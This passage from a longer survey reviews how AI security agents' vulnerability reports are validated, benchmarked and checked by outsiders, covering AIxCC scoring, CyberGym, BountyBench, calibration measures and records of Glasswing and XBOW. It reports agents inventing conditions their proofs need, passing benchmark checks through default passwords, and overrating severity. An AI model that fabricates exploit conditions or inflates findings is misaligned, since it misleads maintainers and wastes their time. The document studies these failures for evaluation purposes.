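The highest tier that models can reach also keeps changing as newer models are released. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI reports an ExploitBench score of 73.5% for the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, close to Mythos Preview's 74.2%. Reaching a tier proves that the flaw is at least that exploitable, but failing to reach the next one shows only that the model tested didn't do so within its budget.

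Lee and Brumley point out that fixed checks like these can also supply rewards for training. The same submission always receives the same grade, whereas a language model judge may grade it differently each time. The grade usually arrives within seconds, so there is no long wait for a maintainer's verdict. But these checks reward an agent for building a stronger attack rather than for describing a weak one accurately.

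### What a working proof leaves open

The system a validator tests may differ from the one people use. XBOW had to change default passwords before testing, because otherwise many agents "succeeded" by logging in as an administrator. In Antiproof, a language model prepares the test environment and infers from documentation what an attacker could control. Shakevsky and colleagues reviewed the environments by hand, but they warn that special hardware and logins through other companies can be hard to imitate, so the validator may accept false flaws or reject real ones.

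An attack that works with some protections switched off might fail against the product people actually run. ExploitBench leaves V8's normal defences on, but *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that another benchmark, ExploitGym, switches some protections off in its standard test.

A successful attack may also use a different flaw from the one in the report. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret that proves code execution in 226 tasks, but it used the intended flaw in only 157. The other 69 attacks were real, and fixing only the reported flaw would not stop them. Oke and colleagues call their own checker "mechanism blind" because it can pass an attack that uses a different flaw. When they test a particular flaw, they also check that the attack used the expected entry point and method.

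Sometimes the proof works only because the agent invented the conditions it needs. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a post by the software developer defnull, describes several such reports that defnull received. One warned that an attacker could run code on a server if the secret key protecting its cookies had leaked. Another showed an internal function failing on bad input, but its proof called the function directly and bypassed the checks that normally surround it. Running this proof would reproduce the failure the report described.

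The developer sees this most often when someone asks an AI tool to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious flaws. The post recommends asking for a proof of the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or a plausible explanation of how each condition could arise. If the attack requires an earlier break-in, the reader should count only the harm it adds to what the attacker could already do. With the leaked key, for example, the leak may be the more serious problem.

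A severity score won't necessarily reveal an invented condition, because CVSS assessors have to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. Someone has to judge whether the condition is reasonable before the score is much use.

Even a realistic proof may not apply to everyone who uses the software. Many programs include libraries written by others, and a flaw in a library matters to a program only if an attacker can reach it there. *VEX-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on 75 real cases of this kind. The best two scored about 80% on judging whether the flaw was exploitable, using a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. Only GPT-5.5 scored above 70% on identifying the reason, so a model can get the verdict right and still give a maintainer the wrong explanation.

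Some proofs show the software working as intended. Dolan-Gavitt mentions programs for home storage devices that deliberately let users read any file on the server. An agent can retrieve the planted string there without bypassing any restriction the maintainers meant to enforce.

A successful attack does not by itself establish severity. Suppose a validator confirms that an attacker can read confidential files over the network, with no effect on integrity or availability. The CVSS score is 7.5 (High) if any visitor can do this, but 4.9 (Medium) if it requires an administrator account. The planted string would be the same in both cases, so the report also needs to state which account, if any, the attack used.

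Crumbsheet raises a similar problem. Antiproof's check for denial of service can accept a proof if a process dies or if the service stops responding. A check that tested whether the process had died would accept the recipe, while one that tested whether visitors could still use the site would probably reject it. Both results would be accurate, but only the second check would help a reader tell a one-second interruption from a long outage.

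### Real flaws without a proof

The main argument against requiring a proof is that it would hide real vulnerabilities. In its main test, AXE failed to confirm 28 of 40 vulnerabilities, all rated critical. Reporting only the flaws AXE could exploit would have left out 70% of them. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, so current systems would probably miss fewer. But Ulysses used newer models and proved only 10 of 25 known flaws when given public information about them.

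Attempts often fail because the agent makes a mistake. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of AXE's failures, some of which had several causes. In 15, the agent had misunderstood what the flaw allowed. In 11, it had attacked through the wrong part of the application or in the wrong way, and in 11 it hadn't met a necessary condition, such as logging in first. In two, it had concluded too early that the flaw wasn't exploitable.

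Ulysses's agent made a similar mistake with rConfig, a program for managing network equipment. Without hints, it found the vulnerable code but wrongly thought a protection used elsewhere in the program covered it, so it never proved the attack worked. It succeeded when given the public facts about the flaw.

Other flaws don't have an effect that existing validators can recognise. Neither Antiproof nor Ulysses covers cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, though XBOW has a check for it. Dolan-Gavitt considers mistakes in access rules and business logic especially hard to validate, because a program can't easily tell whether a user should have been allowed to do something. If bounty programs accept only findings with automatic proof, agents will have more reason to look for flaws that are easy to check than for those that do the most harm.

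Public records also suggest that proof is often missing for accepted vulnerabilities. Oke and colleagues sampled the 1,560 reviewed advisories that GitHub published in May 2026 and estimate that about half had no proof of exploitation. Some finders may have sent a proof privately, so we can't infer from this how many reports a strict proof requirement would have excluded.

When AXE can't confirm a flaw, Sajadi and colleagues have it summarize what it tried and observed, and they keep the report in the queue for a person to review. This makes more work for maintainers than discarding every unproved finding, but it keeps real flaws from being discarded too. It also lets the agent state accurately that it suspects a vulnerability but hasn't managed to exploit it.

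## Benchmarks and competitions: what is scored and what false claims cost

A validator determines whether one claim holds. Benchmarks and competitions combine many verdicts into a score, so their designers must also decide whether and how much to penalize wrong claims. Some deduct points for these and others ignore them. A few studies count false alarms or measure how well stated confidence matches the results.

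### A competition that charged for wrong submissions

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written for the competition.

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points. A proof that made a program crash reproducibly earned 2 points, a working patch 6, and a correct verdict on a code scanner's warning 1. These values fell gradually to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each team's total on a challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

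```
multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴
```

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 0.9999, so the team loses practically nothing. At 40% it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87, and the team loses 13% of its points. (One finalist's paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), prints the exponent as a divisor, which would give 0.975 and 0.85.)

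The organisers wanted to deter brute-force guessing, but the formula does so only mildly. Suppose a system has ten accepted proofs on one challenge, each worth 2 points, and could submit another that may not work.

| Wrong submissions so far | Accuracy | Score | Cost of one more wrong submission | Chance of success above which submitting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 | 0.001 | Under 0.1% |
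| 10 | 50% | 18.8 | 0.26 | 11% |
| 30 | 25% | 13.7 | 0.21 | 9% |

In this example the threshold never rises much above 11%, far below the 75% in Kalai and colleagues' stricter rule. That may be reasonable for a competition, where a computer checks every proof and a wrong one wastes no one's time. A maintainer would want a much higher threshold.

The rules also counted some honest corrections as inaccurate. If a system changed its verdict on a scanner's warning, only the last verdict could score, and each earlier one lowered its accuracy. The same happened when a team replaced a patch with a better one. A duplicate of a working proof didn't lower a team's accuracy, but only the last version scored, and it was worth fewer points by then.

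Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, using the competition's database. Several of them had competed, including members of the winning team. The multiplier reduced the scores of five of the seven teams by at most 1.1 points each. Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points, and Theori lost 16.3, which dropped it out of second place. Without the penalty, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0, but it finished behind them, with 210.7 to their 219.4. Only 61.8% of Theori's proofs and 31.7% of its patches were accurate, mostly because it made bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8, and the researchers attribute most of the gaps between teams to which teams' systems kept running.

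### How the teams responded

Team Atlanta's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), says that false submissions significantly lower a team's score and push teams to put accuracy first. Trail of Bits (2025) reported 90% accuracy for its own system and thought the system stood out for accurately pairing proofs with patches. Under the scoring formula, though, a team could be wrong fairly often before losing much of its score.

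The teams were most careful with claims they couldn't prove. Three of the systems could write a patch for a suspected flaw without triggering it. Theori's system held such patches for at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its patches for proven flaws had been doing well. Fuzzing Brain's system waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. All three also limited how many of these patches they submitted.

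A cautious approach to the scanner warnings scored poorly. The organisers sent out 13 warnings, of which 8 were real and 5 false. Trail of Bits' system gave a verdict only when one of its own proofs matched a warning. It judged one warning correctly and no others, earning 1.0 point. Team 42-b3yond-6ug's system, which relied mainly on a language model to judge the warnings, got 10 of the 13 right and earned 9.7 points. Its accuracy penalty for the whole competition was 0.3.

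Trail of Bits' approach of requiring proof also could never show that a warning was false, because a proof can confirm a warning but failing to find one doesn't refute it. Proof didn't guarantee a correct verdict either, as Team Atlanta used the same approach and wrongly matched its proofs to two of the false warnings.

Teams could bundle a proof of a vulnerability with the patch that fixed it, and this part of the score could be negative. A correct bundle earned up to 4 extra points, or up to 7 with a matching scanner warning. Wrongly pairing a valid proof with a valid patch lost as many points as a correct pairing would have earned, so teams could expect to gain points only if the match was more likely right than wrong. They got 91 of 99 bundles right. The penalty can't fully explain this accuracy, because most of the patches had been built around the proof they were paired with.

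A patch also counted only if it stopped every input that any team had found to trigger the flaw. Before the final, Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) predicted that this rule would favour patches that fix the cause of a flaw over ones that block particular inputs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team's proofs could lower its rivals' accuracy. Maintainers rarely have anyone with such a direct interest in disproving the reports they receive.

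Some of the systems judged their own proofs more strictly than the organisers did. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but systems that ran theirs only once discarded valid proofs. The automatic checks for patches were too lenient. When Zhang, Park and colleagues later had Claude Code repair the competition's flaws, 53 of its patches passed every automatic check, but experts found 20 of them wrong.

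### Benchmarks that ignore wrong claims

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures success in dollars. It includes 25 rebuilt open-source systems containing 40 vulnerabilities that had earned researchers bounties of $10 to $30,485 each. An agent that finds one of these vulnerabilities gets credit for the original bounty.

To check whether an agent has found a real vulnerability, the benchmark runs the agent's attack script on the vulnerable system and on repaired versions. The script must report success on the vulnerable system and failure on at least one repaired version, so a script that always reported success would fail. An attack on a genuine flaw that the researchers didn't know about would also fail, unless it visibly damaged the system, because none of the repairs would stop it.

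Assigning dollar values to vulnerabilities separates agents that a count would rank equally. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini each found 5% of the vulnerabilities, but Claude Code's were worth $1,350 and Codex's $2,400. The best agent, Codex with o3, found 12.5%, worth $3,720. These models all date from 2025.

BountyBench deducts nothing for a failed claim. Agents had up to three attempts at each task, and the only cost the researchers recorded was that of running the model. The total is therefore closer to a bounty hunter's income than to a company's net benefit, which would also account for the time spent checking bad reports.

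*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't penalize wrong claims. It contains 1,507 memory-safety flaws from 188 projects. In the main test, the agent gets a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the program before the official fix but not after it. The agent can submit an input, see the result and try again, and the score is the share of flaws it eventually reproduces.

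This makes CyberGym a good test of whether agents can turn a description into a proof. It doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms, because every task in the main test contains a flaw, so "I found nothing" is never the right answer. It also gives an agent the same score whether it succeeds on its first try or its fiftieth.

The best agents reproduced about 20% of the flaws in CyberGym in 2025. By May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported 88.45% for MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports 96% for a later version, but with a looser score that counts any crash. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark, since some remaining failures come from mismatched descriptions, patches and test programs.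 *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to discovering and patching flaws, with 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most security benchmarks grade the outcome, such as a crash or a captured secret, regardless of the agent's method. They usually don't grade the agent's written account of the flaw, so an agent can top a leaderboard while its reports exaggerate anything the attack didn't demonstrate.

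### Counting false alarms

Microsoft tested MDASH for false alarms on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses in job interviews for security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and the company has never published it, so language models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21, with no false positives "in this run".

This is a good result, but 21 findings are too few to establish a precision close to 100%. If each finding independently had a 90% chance of being real, a system would still get all 21 right about one time in nine, and at 87%, about one time in twenty. The run is therefore strong evidence against a precision of 60% but weak evidence against 90%.

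The driver is also an unusually favourable test, because false alarms come from sound code, and a sample driver with 21 flaws has far less of it than an operating system does. The result doesn't show whether the system would avoid false alarms across millions of lines of sound code, or whether its severity ratings were right.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It rediscovered 96% of 28 confirmed flaws in one and all 7 in the other. The company cautions that these figures don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. They measure only recall, the share of known flaws found, which doesn't account for false alarms.

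*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how often agents misjudge warnings from code scanners, either by accepting false alarms or by dismissing real vulnerabilities. Its largest test used 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a flaw and 1,325 without. Between them, four scanners had flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6.3%.

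The same agent also dismissed 314 real flaws, or 22.25% of those it examined. Precision, the share of flagged programs that have a real flaw, does not count these errors, and it rose from about half to about 93%. Calling a real flaw a false alarm is also a wrong claim, and a more dangerous one if nobody looks at the warning again.

The agent's error rate varied widely by type of flaw. It dismissed only 1.1% of the flaws that let an attacker inject database commands, where it could follow the attacker's input through the code. But it dismissed 84.5% of the weak hashing flaws, and recognizing these requires knowing which algorithms are no longer safe. An average miss rate of 22% would mislead anyone whose software mostly has one kind of flaw.

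Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 warnings from real Java projects and 50 from recent C and C++ projects. The table shows how differently the agents handled the trade-off.

| Warnings | Agent and model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java test programs | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Real Java projects | Aider, Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 21% |
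| Real Java projects | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% |
| Real C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% |

GPT-5 filtered out almost all the false warnings, but also two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek kept all the real flaws but left most of the false warnings in place. The samples are small, and one researcher labelled nearly all of the Java warnings alone, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The models are also from 2025.

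On the C and C++ projects, most of the difference came from letting the model explore the code itself, following one clue to the next. Without that ability, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 36% of the false alarms, and it did no better when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the agent had opened.

More exploration made DeepSeek worse, however. In 145 cases, the model correctly called a warning false when asked directly, but called it a real vulnerability when working as an agent. It had moved from checking the warning to looking for anything that might be wrong, such as a missing cookie setting or an error message that revealed too much. The agents in the study also tended to assume the worst case. In some tests, they reported a weak encryption method as a vulnerability even though the program could never reach that code. The same habits inflate severity ratings, although this task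 did not ask for them.

### How to measure calibration

All of these scores treat a claim as either right or wrong. To check whether an agent's stated confidence is useful, researchers group its findings by confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the share of findings that were real. A reliability diagram plots that share against the stated confidence. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

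The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

```
error = sum over groups of  (findings in group / all findings)
                            × |share real − average confidence|
```

Suppose an agent gives 50 findings a confidence of 90%, and 35 of them (70%) are real. It gives another 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of them (60%) are real. The first group has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none. Each group contains half the findings, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. On the diagram, the first group lies well below the diagonal and the second lies on it.

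The error does not show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident, and it depends on how the findings are grouped. If the agent had given the 60% group a confidence of 50% instead, and 35 of the findings in that group had been real, the error would be 0.20. But with all 100 findings in a single group, the average confidence and the share of real findings would both be 70%, and the error would be zero.

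Chance also adds to measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated agent made 50 claims at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, its measured error would average about 0.04, because the share of correct claims in each group would rarely match the stated confidence exactly. With smaller groups, the average error would be larger.

Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates real findings from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the agent in the example scores only 0.55. The first section described two perfectly calibrated agents. The one that gave every finding 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the one that split its findings between 90% and 15% has an AUROC of 0.875.

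*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the system of the same name, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to write rules that recognise web requests exploiting known vulnerabilities. For each rule, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates the probability that the rule misses attacks and the probability that it reacts to something merely associated with the vulnerability. The system turns these estimates into two scores and multiplies them to get an overall confidence.

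On 100 rules, this judge had a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it gave a good rule higher confidence than a bad one three times out of four. The calibration error is harder to interpret with so few rules. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of around 0.10 by chance if the rules fell into ten equal groups spread evenly from low to high confidence.

The standard for a good rule was also indirect. A rule passed if more than 70% of the internet addresses whose requests it matched were already known to be malicious. Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasoning with an expert's on nine rules. The judge agreed with the expert on six. On the other three, it was overconfident and missed limitations that the expert had noticed.

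The judge was still useful. In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, RuleForge used the judge's scores and reasons to revise weak rules, and produced 67% fewer false positives with the same number of good rules. A confidence score evidently doesn't have to be well calibrated to help with sorting. But the judge rated detection rules, which are short and fairly uniform, so its results may not carry over to vulnerability reports.

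### Inflated severity carries no penalty

None of the evaluations described here deducts points from an agent for overstating severity. In AIxCC, every proven flaw had the same base value of 2 points, whether it stopped a program for a second or gave an attacker full control of the machine. Teams could attach a written description to a bundle, but it had no direct effect on the bundle's score. A system that proved a crash like Crumbsheet's would have earned the same score whether it described the crash accurately or called it a takeover.

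BountyBench comes closer to scoring severity, since larger bounties usually go to more serious flaws. But its bounty values come from what companies once paid, so exaggerating severity neither helps nor hurts an agent's score. CyberGym doesn't score severity, and ExploitBench grades the capability an attack demonstrates, regardless of what the agent says about it. Feng and colleagues measured severity errors, but on reports people had written, so their results don't show how a model rates its own discoveries.

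Contests for human researchers award more points for more severe findings. In Cantina's competitions, a High finding earns 10 points and a Medium finding earns 3, before any reduction for duplicates, so getting a Medium finding accepted as High more than triples its points.

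## Records of deployed agents checked by outsiders

When an agent searches real software, it leaves a record of the severity it first gave each finding, which benchmarks don't provide. Researchers can compare those ratings with the ones other people gave later. The largest such record comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. From April 2026, about 50 partner organisations searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had six security firms check the results.

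According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software as of May 22 and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside firms did nearly all of this work, and Anthropic's staff did the rest.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and High or Critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
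| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The model was therefore wrong about severity three times as often as about whether the flaw existed. Of the 1,587 real findings, 31% didn't deserve a High or Critical rating. The model probably overrated more findings than this, because a Critical finding that reviewers lowered to High still counts as confirmed here.

Anthropic sells access to its models, chose which findings to send for review, and paid the firms that reviewed them. A paid reviewer may be lenient, but the firms also write the reports that go to maintainers, so their reputations could suffer if a flaw turns out not to exist. The severity figures are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes them somewhat easier to believe.

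"Real" has a fairly broad meaning in these figures. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws already reported by someone else and flaws the maintainer won't fix. A maintainer might decline to fix a bug because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms reproduce each issue, so the 90.6% is good evidence that the flaws exist and that someone else can trigger them. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could use them.

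Agreement on severity was much better in an earlier check. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, matching the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more Critical vulnerabilities and thousands more High ones.

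April's rate of exact agreement didn't hold in the May sample, which was almost nine times as large. Reviewers moved 31% of the real findings in that sample below High, so exact agreement on the real findings was at most 69%. The April reports came from the bugs Anthropic considered most severe after its own triage, so they may have been unusually clear cases.

### What a sample of high ratings can't show

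The May figures don't show whether Mythos Preview leans towards high ratings. The reviewers looked only at findings the model had rated High or Critical, so on this measure its only possible error was to rate a flaw too high. A flaw that deserved High but that the model had called Medium would not be in the sample.

Suppose an agent overrates flaws as often as it underrates them. It rates 1,000 real flaws, of which 500 deserve High and 500 deserve Medium, and gives 20% of each group the other rating. It therefore rates 500 flaws High, 100 of which deserve Medium. Somebody who checks only those 500 will find the 100 overrated flaws but miss the 100 underrated ones, which the agent rated Medium.

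High ratings are wrong even more often when severe flaws are rare. If only 200 flaws deserve High and 800 deserve Medium, an agent with the same error rates will rate 160 flaws from each group High. Half of its High ratings are then wrong, even though it is no more likely to misjudge a Medium flaw than a High one. An agent with no tendency to overrate severity could therefore produce Anthropic's 31%.

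The 31% figure still helps a maintainer judge how far to trust a "High" rating on one of these reports. To measure bias in the ratings, reviewers would need a random sample from every severity level, including the findings the model rated Low. Feng and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence of bias, because the models rated reports of all severities and their errors were still mostly too high.

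Selection also affects Anthropic's estimate of the total. The company applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 High or Critical vulnerabilities. That assumes the 4,450 unassessed findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones. If only 40% of them were confirmed, the total would be about 2,900.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, also urges caution about whether Mythos's findings are real. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so the high share of real ones may reflect only the best candidates. An average can also hide large differences between projects. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that in a scan of curl, only one of the five findings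 that Mythos Preview had labelled confirmed proved to be a vulnerability.

### Ratings from maintainers and outside companies

Maintainers eventually give many of these flaws their own severity rating, usually in a published advisory. In September 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two ratings wherever Anthropic's public ledger listed both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings High or Critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers must therefore have lowered at least 44% of Claude's High and Critical ratings to Medium or Low, and more if they also raised some of its lower ratings to High or Critical.

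Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so the company benefits if customers distrust the severity ratings that come with AI findings. But Anthropic published the ratings he compared.

Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a lower rating makes their software look safer and their work less urgent. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of CVE scores, vendors tended to rate flaws higher than NVD did, so a general habit of playing down flaws seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding.

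Echo did a smaller check on the 27 findings that had CVE numbers by late May, comparing Mythos Preview's ratings with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' ratings.

| Severity | Mythos Preview | Independent scoring and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws. The model overrated 13 and underrated one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. Only one of its eight Critical ratings held. Echo sells security for software supply chains, and 27 flaws are a small sample, but Help Net Security describes two of the cases in enough detail to show what went wrong.

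One flaw was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs. Mythos Preview rated it Critical because an attacker could control tasks belonging to other users. The maintainers scored it 2.3, which is Low. The attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about.

The other flaw was in the storage program MinIO. The model rated it Critical, an outside firm rated it High, and MinIO settled on Medium because the attack requires a root credential for the whole cluster and only lets the attacker read data. In both cases, the flaw existed, but the model's rating didn't account for how much access the attacker needed beforehand.

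Neither comparison can show which of the eight CVSS judgments usually go wrong. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) notes that the ledger gives severity as a word without the CVSS vector. The assessors may not have used the same standard. In his September analysis, Garrity suspects that Claude received a generic request for a rating and thinks that a prompt written by a severity expert might produce much better ratings.

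He also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, partly because the ledger then contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws entries that duplicate a known issue or get a new identifier after an edit. His complaint about bookkeeping is stronger, because the dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed only 202 as fixed.

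### The ledger in November 2026

Anthropic's ledger includes a hash for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the finding's full details, including the reproduction steps, Claude's severity rating and the firm's rating if there is one. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether they have changed, so Anthropic can't secretly lower a rating after publishing the hash. The hash doesn't prove that Claude gave its rating before the outside review, though, because Anthropic sometimes computes the hash later than the date in the ledger.

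By November 2, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, to be real, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The firms had not reviewed another 31,590 candidates. Anthropic counts every crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before triage as a candidate, so there is little reason to expect 94% of the unreviewed ones to be real.

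The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

Claude's severity rating matched the firms' in 88.0% of cases. When they differed, Claude's was higher 169 times and lower 56 times. Most of the overrating involved Critical ratings. The firms kept barely half of these, lowering 110 to High, 8 to Medium and 14 to Low.

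The table also shows the selection problem. A sample of only Claude's High and Critical ratings would contain 167 that the firms lowered and 14 that they raised. Among the Medium ratings, the firms raised 35 and lowered 2.

The firms agreed that 1,373 (96%) of the 1,430 findings Claude rated High or Critical belonged in one of those two levels, compared with only 69% of the real findings in May. The dashboard also covers newer models, so Claude's ratings may have improved, but the way findings enter the ledger could account for much of the difference.

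The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic counted only 1,862 of them as reported to maintainers, and the program gives priority to High and Critical flaws. A finding that a firm lowers from High to Medium is less likely to be reported soon and appear in the table, while one raised from Medium to High is more likely to. The table may therefore show too few cases where Claude overrated a flaw and too many where it underrated one. If the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own, they may also stay close to it, so their judgments might not be fully independent.

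Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) straight to maintainers without going through a firm, so the 94.2% doesn't describe the typical Glasswing report. According to the dashboard, the reports sent directly may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In November, Anthropic also lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

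### XBOW's record on HackerOne

XBOW, whose validators require a working attack, entered its agent in bug bounty programs and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. Here the companies that received the reports judged most of them. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes for about 1,060 submissions:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, meaning accepted but not yet resolved | 303 |
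| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not Applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Lbath and colleagues count the 886 reports in the first five rows as closed and treat 72% of them, the resolved, triaged and duplicate ones, as genuine. Including duplicates makes sense when measuring whether the agent can recognise a real flaw, but a company learns nothing new from them. Only 433 reports, or 49%, were both accepted and new.

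XBOW writes that many of the Informative reports went to programs that exclude certain kinds of flaws, such as those in other companies' software. Excluded flaws can still be real, so 72% may understate how many of the reported flaws were real. But the record also reflects human review, because XBOW's security team checked every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW's staff also withdrew most of the 36 Not Applicable reports themselves.

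The company sells its agent and used the ranking to advertise it. The company also claims in its post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which can't be right if 245 reports ended up as Informative or Not Applicable. HackerOne's Signal score would barely reflect this problem, because it ignores duplicates and Informative reports. With the point values described earlier, these outcomes would average at least 6.1 out of a possible 7.

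XBOW's record contains little evidence about whether its agent inflated severity. According to the post, program owners classified the previous 90 days' submissions as 54 Critical, 242 High, 524 Medium and 65 Low, but the agent's own ratings aren't listed. Those ratings total 885, although companies had accepted or marked as duplicates only 641 reports in the whole campaign. At least 244 ratings must therefore belong to reports that no company had confirmed as genuine, and some of these may be the ratings XBOW submitted.

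Later agents have had higher precision. Lbath and colleagues cite a May 2026 test by a security firm in which 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercially available agent, were valid.

### How much checking happens before a report goes out

XBOW and Anthropic both had people screen the agent's reports before they reached many of the recipients. In a pilot by GitHub and its owner Microsoft, people screened every report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, write that the pilot started with thousands of unfiltered findings and ended with 99 private reports to six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, about 95% of the findings never reached a maintainer as separate reports.

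According to the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's security model scanned the code and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each, spending about two days on each project. The projects included the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

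Many of the findings discarded in the reduction from thousands to 99 were duplicates, and others may have been real but unimportant, so the reduction doesn't mean that the agent was wrong 95% of the time. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's MDASH system, after which the companies named the pilot, has automatic stages for debating, validating and deduplicating findings. If the companies counted the raw findings before those stages, software may have done much of the filtering. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the results, as it announced a new version of its security model alongside them.

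When Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own code, its engineers had to deal with any false findings themselves. The company deliberately set up its agents to report too much, then filtered the results. Its engineers found that Mythos Preview produced fewer hedged findings and clearer reproduction steps than earlier models. Other models had found many of the same bugs but tended to stop before showing whether an attacker could exploit them.

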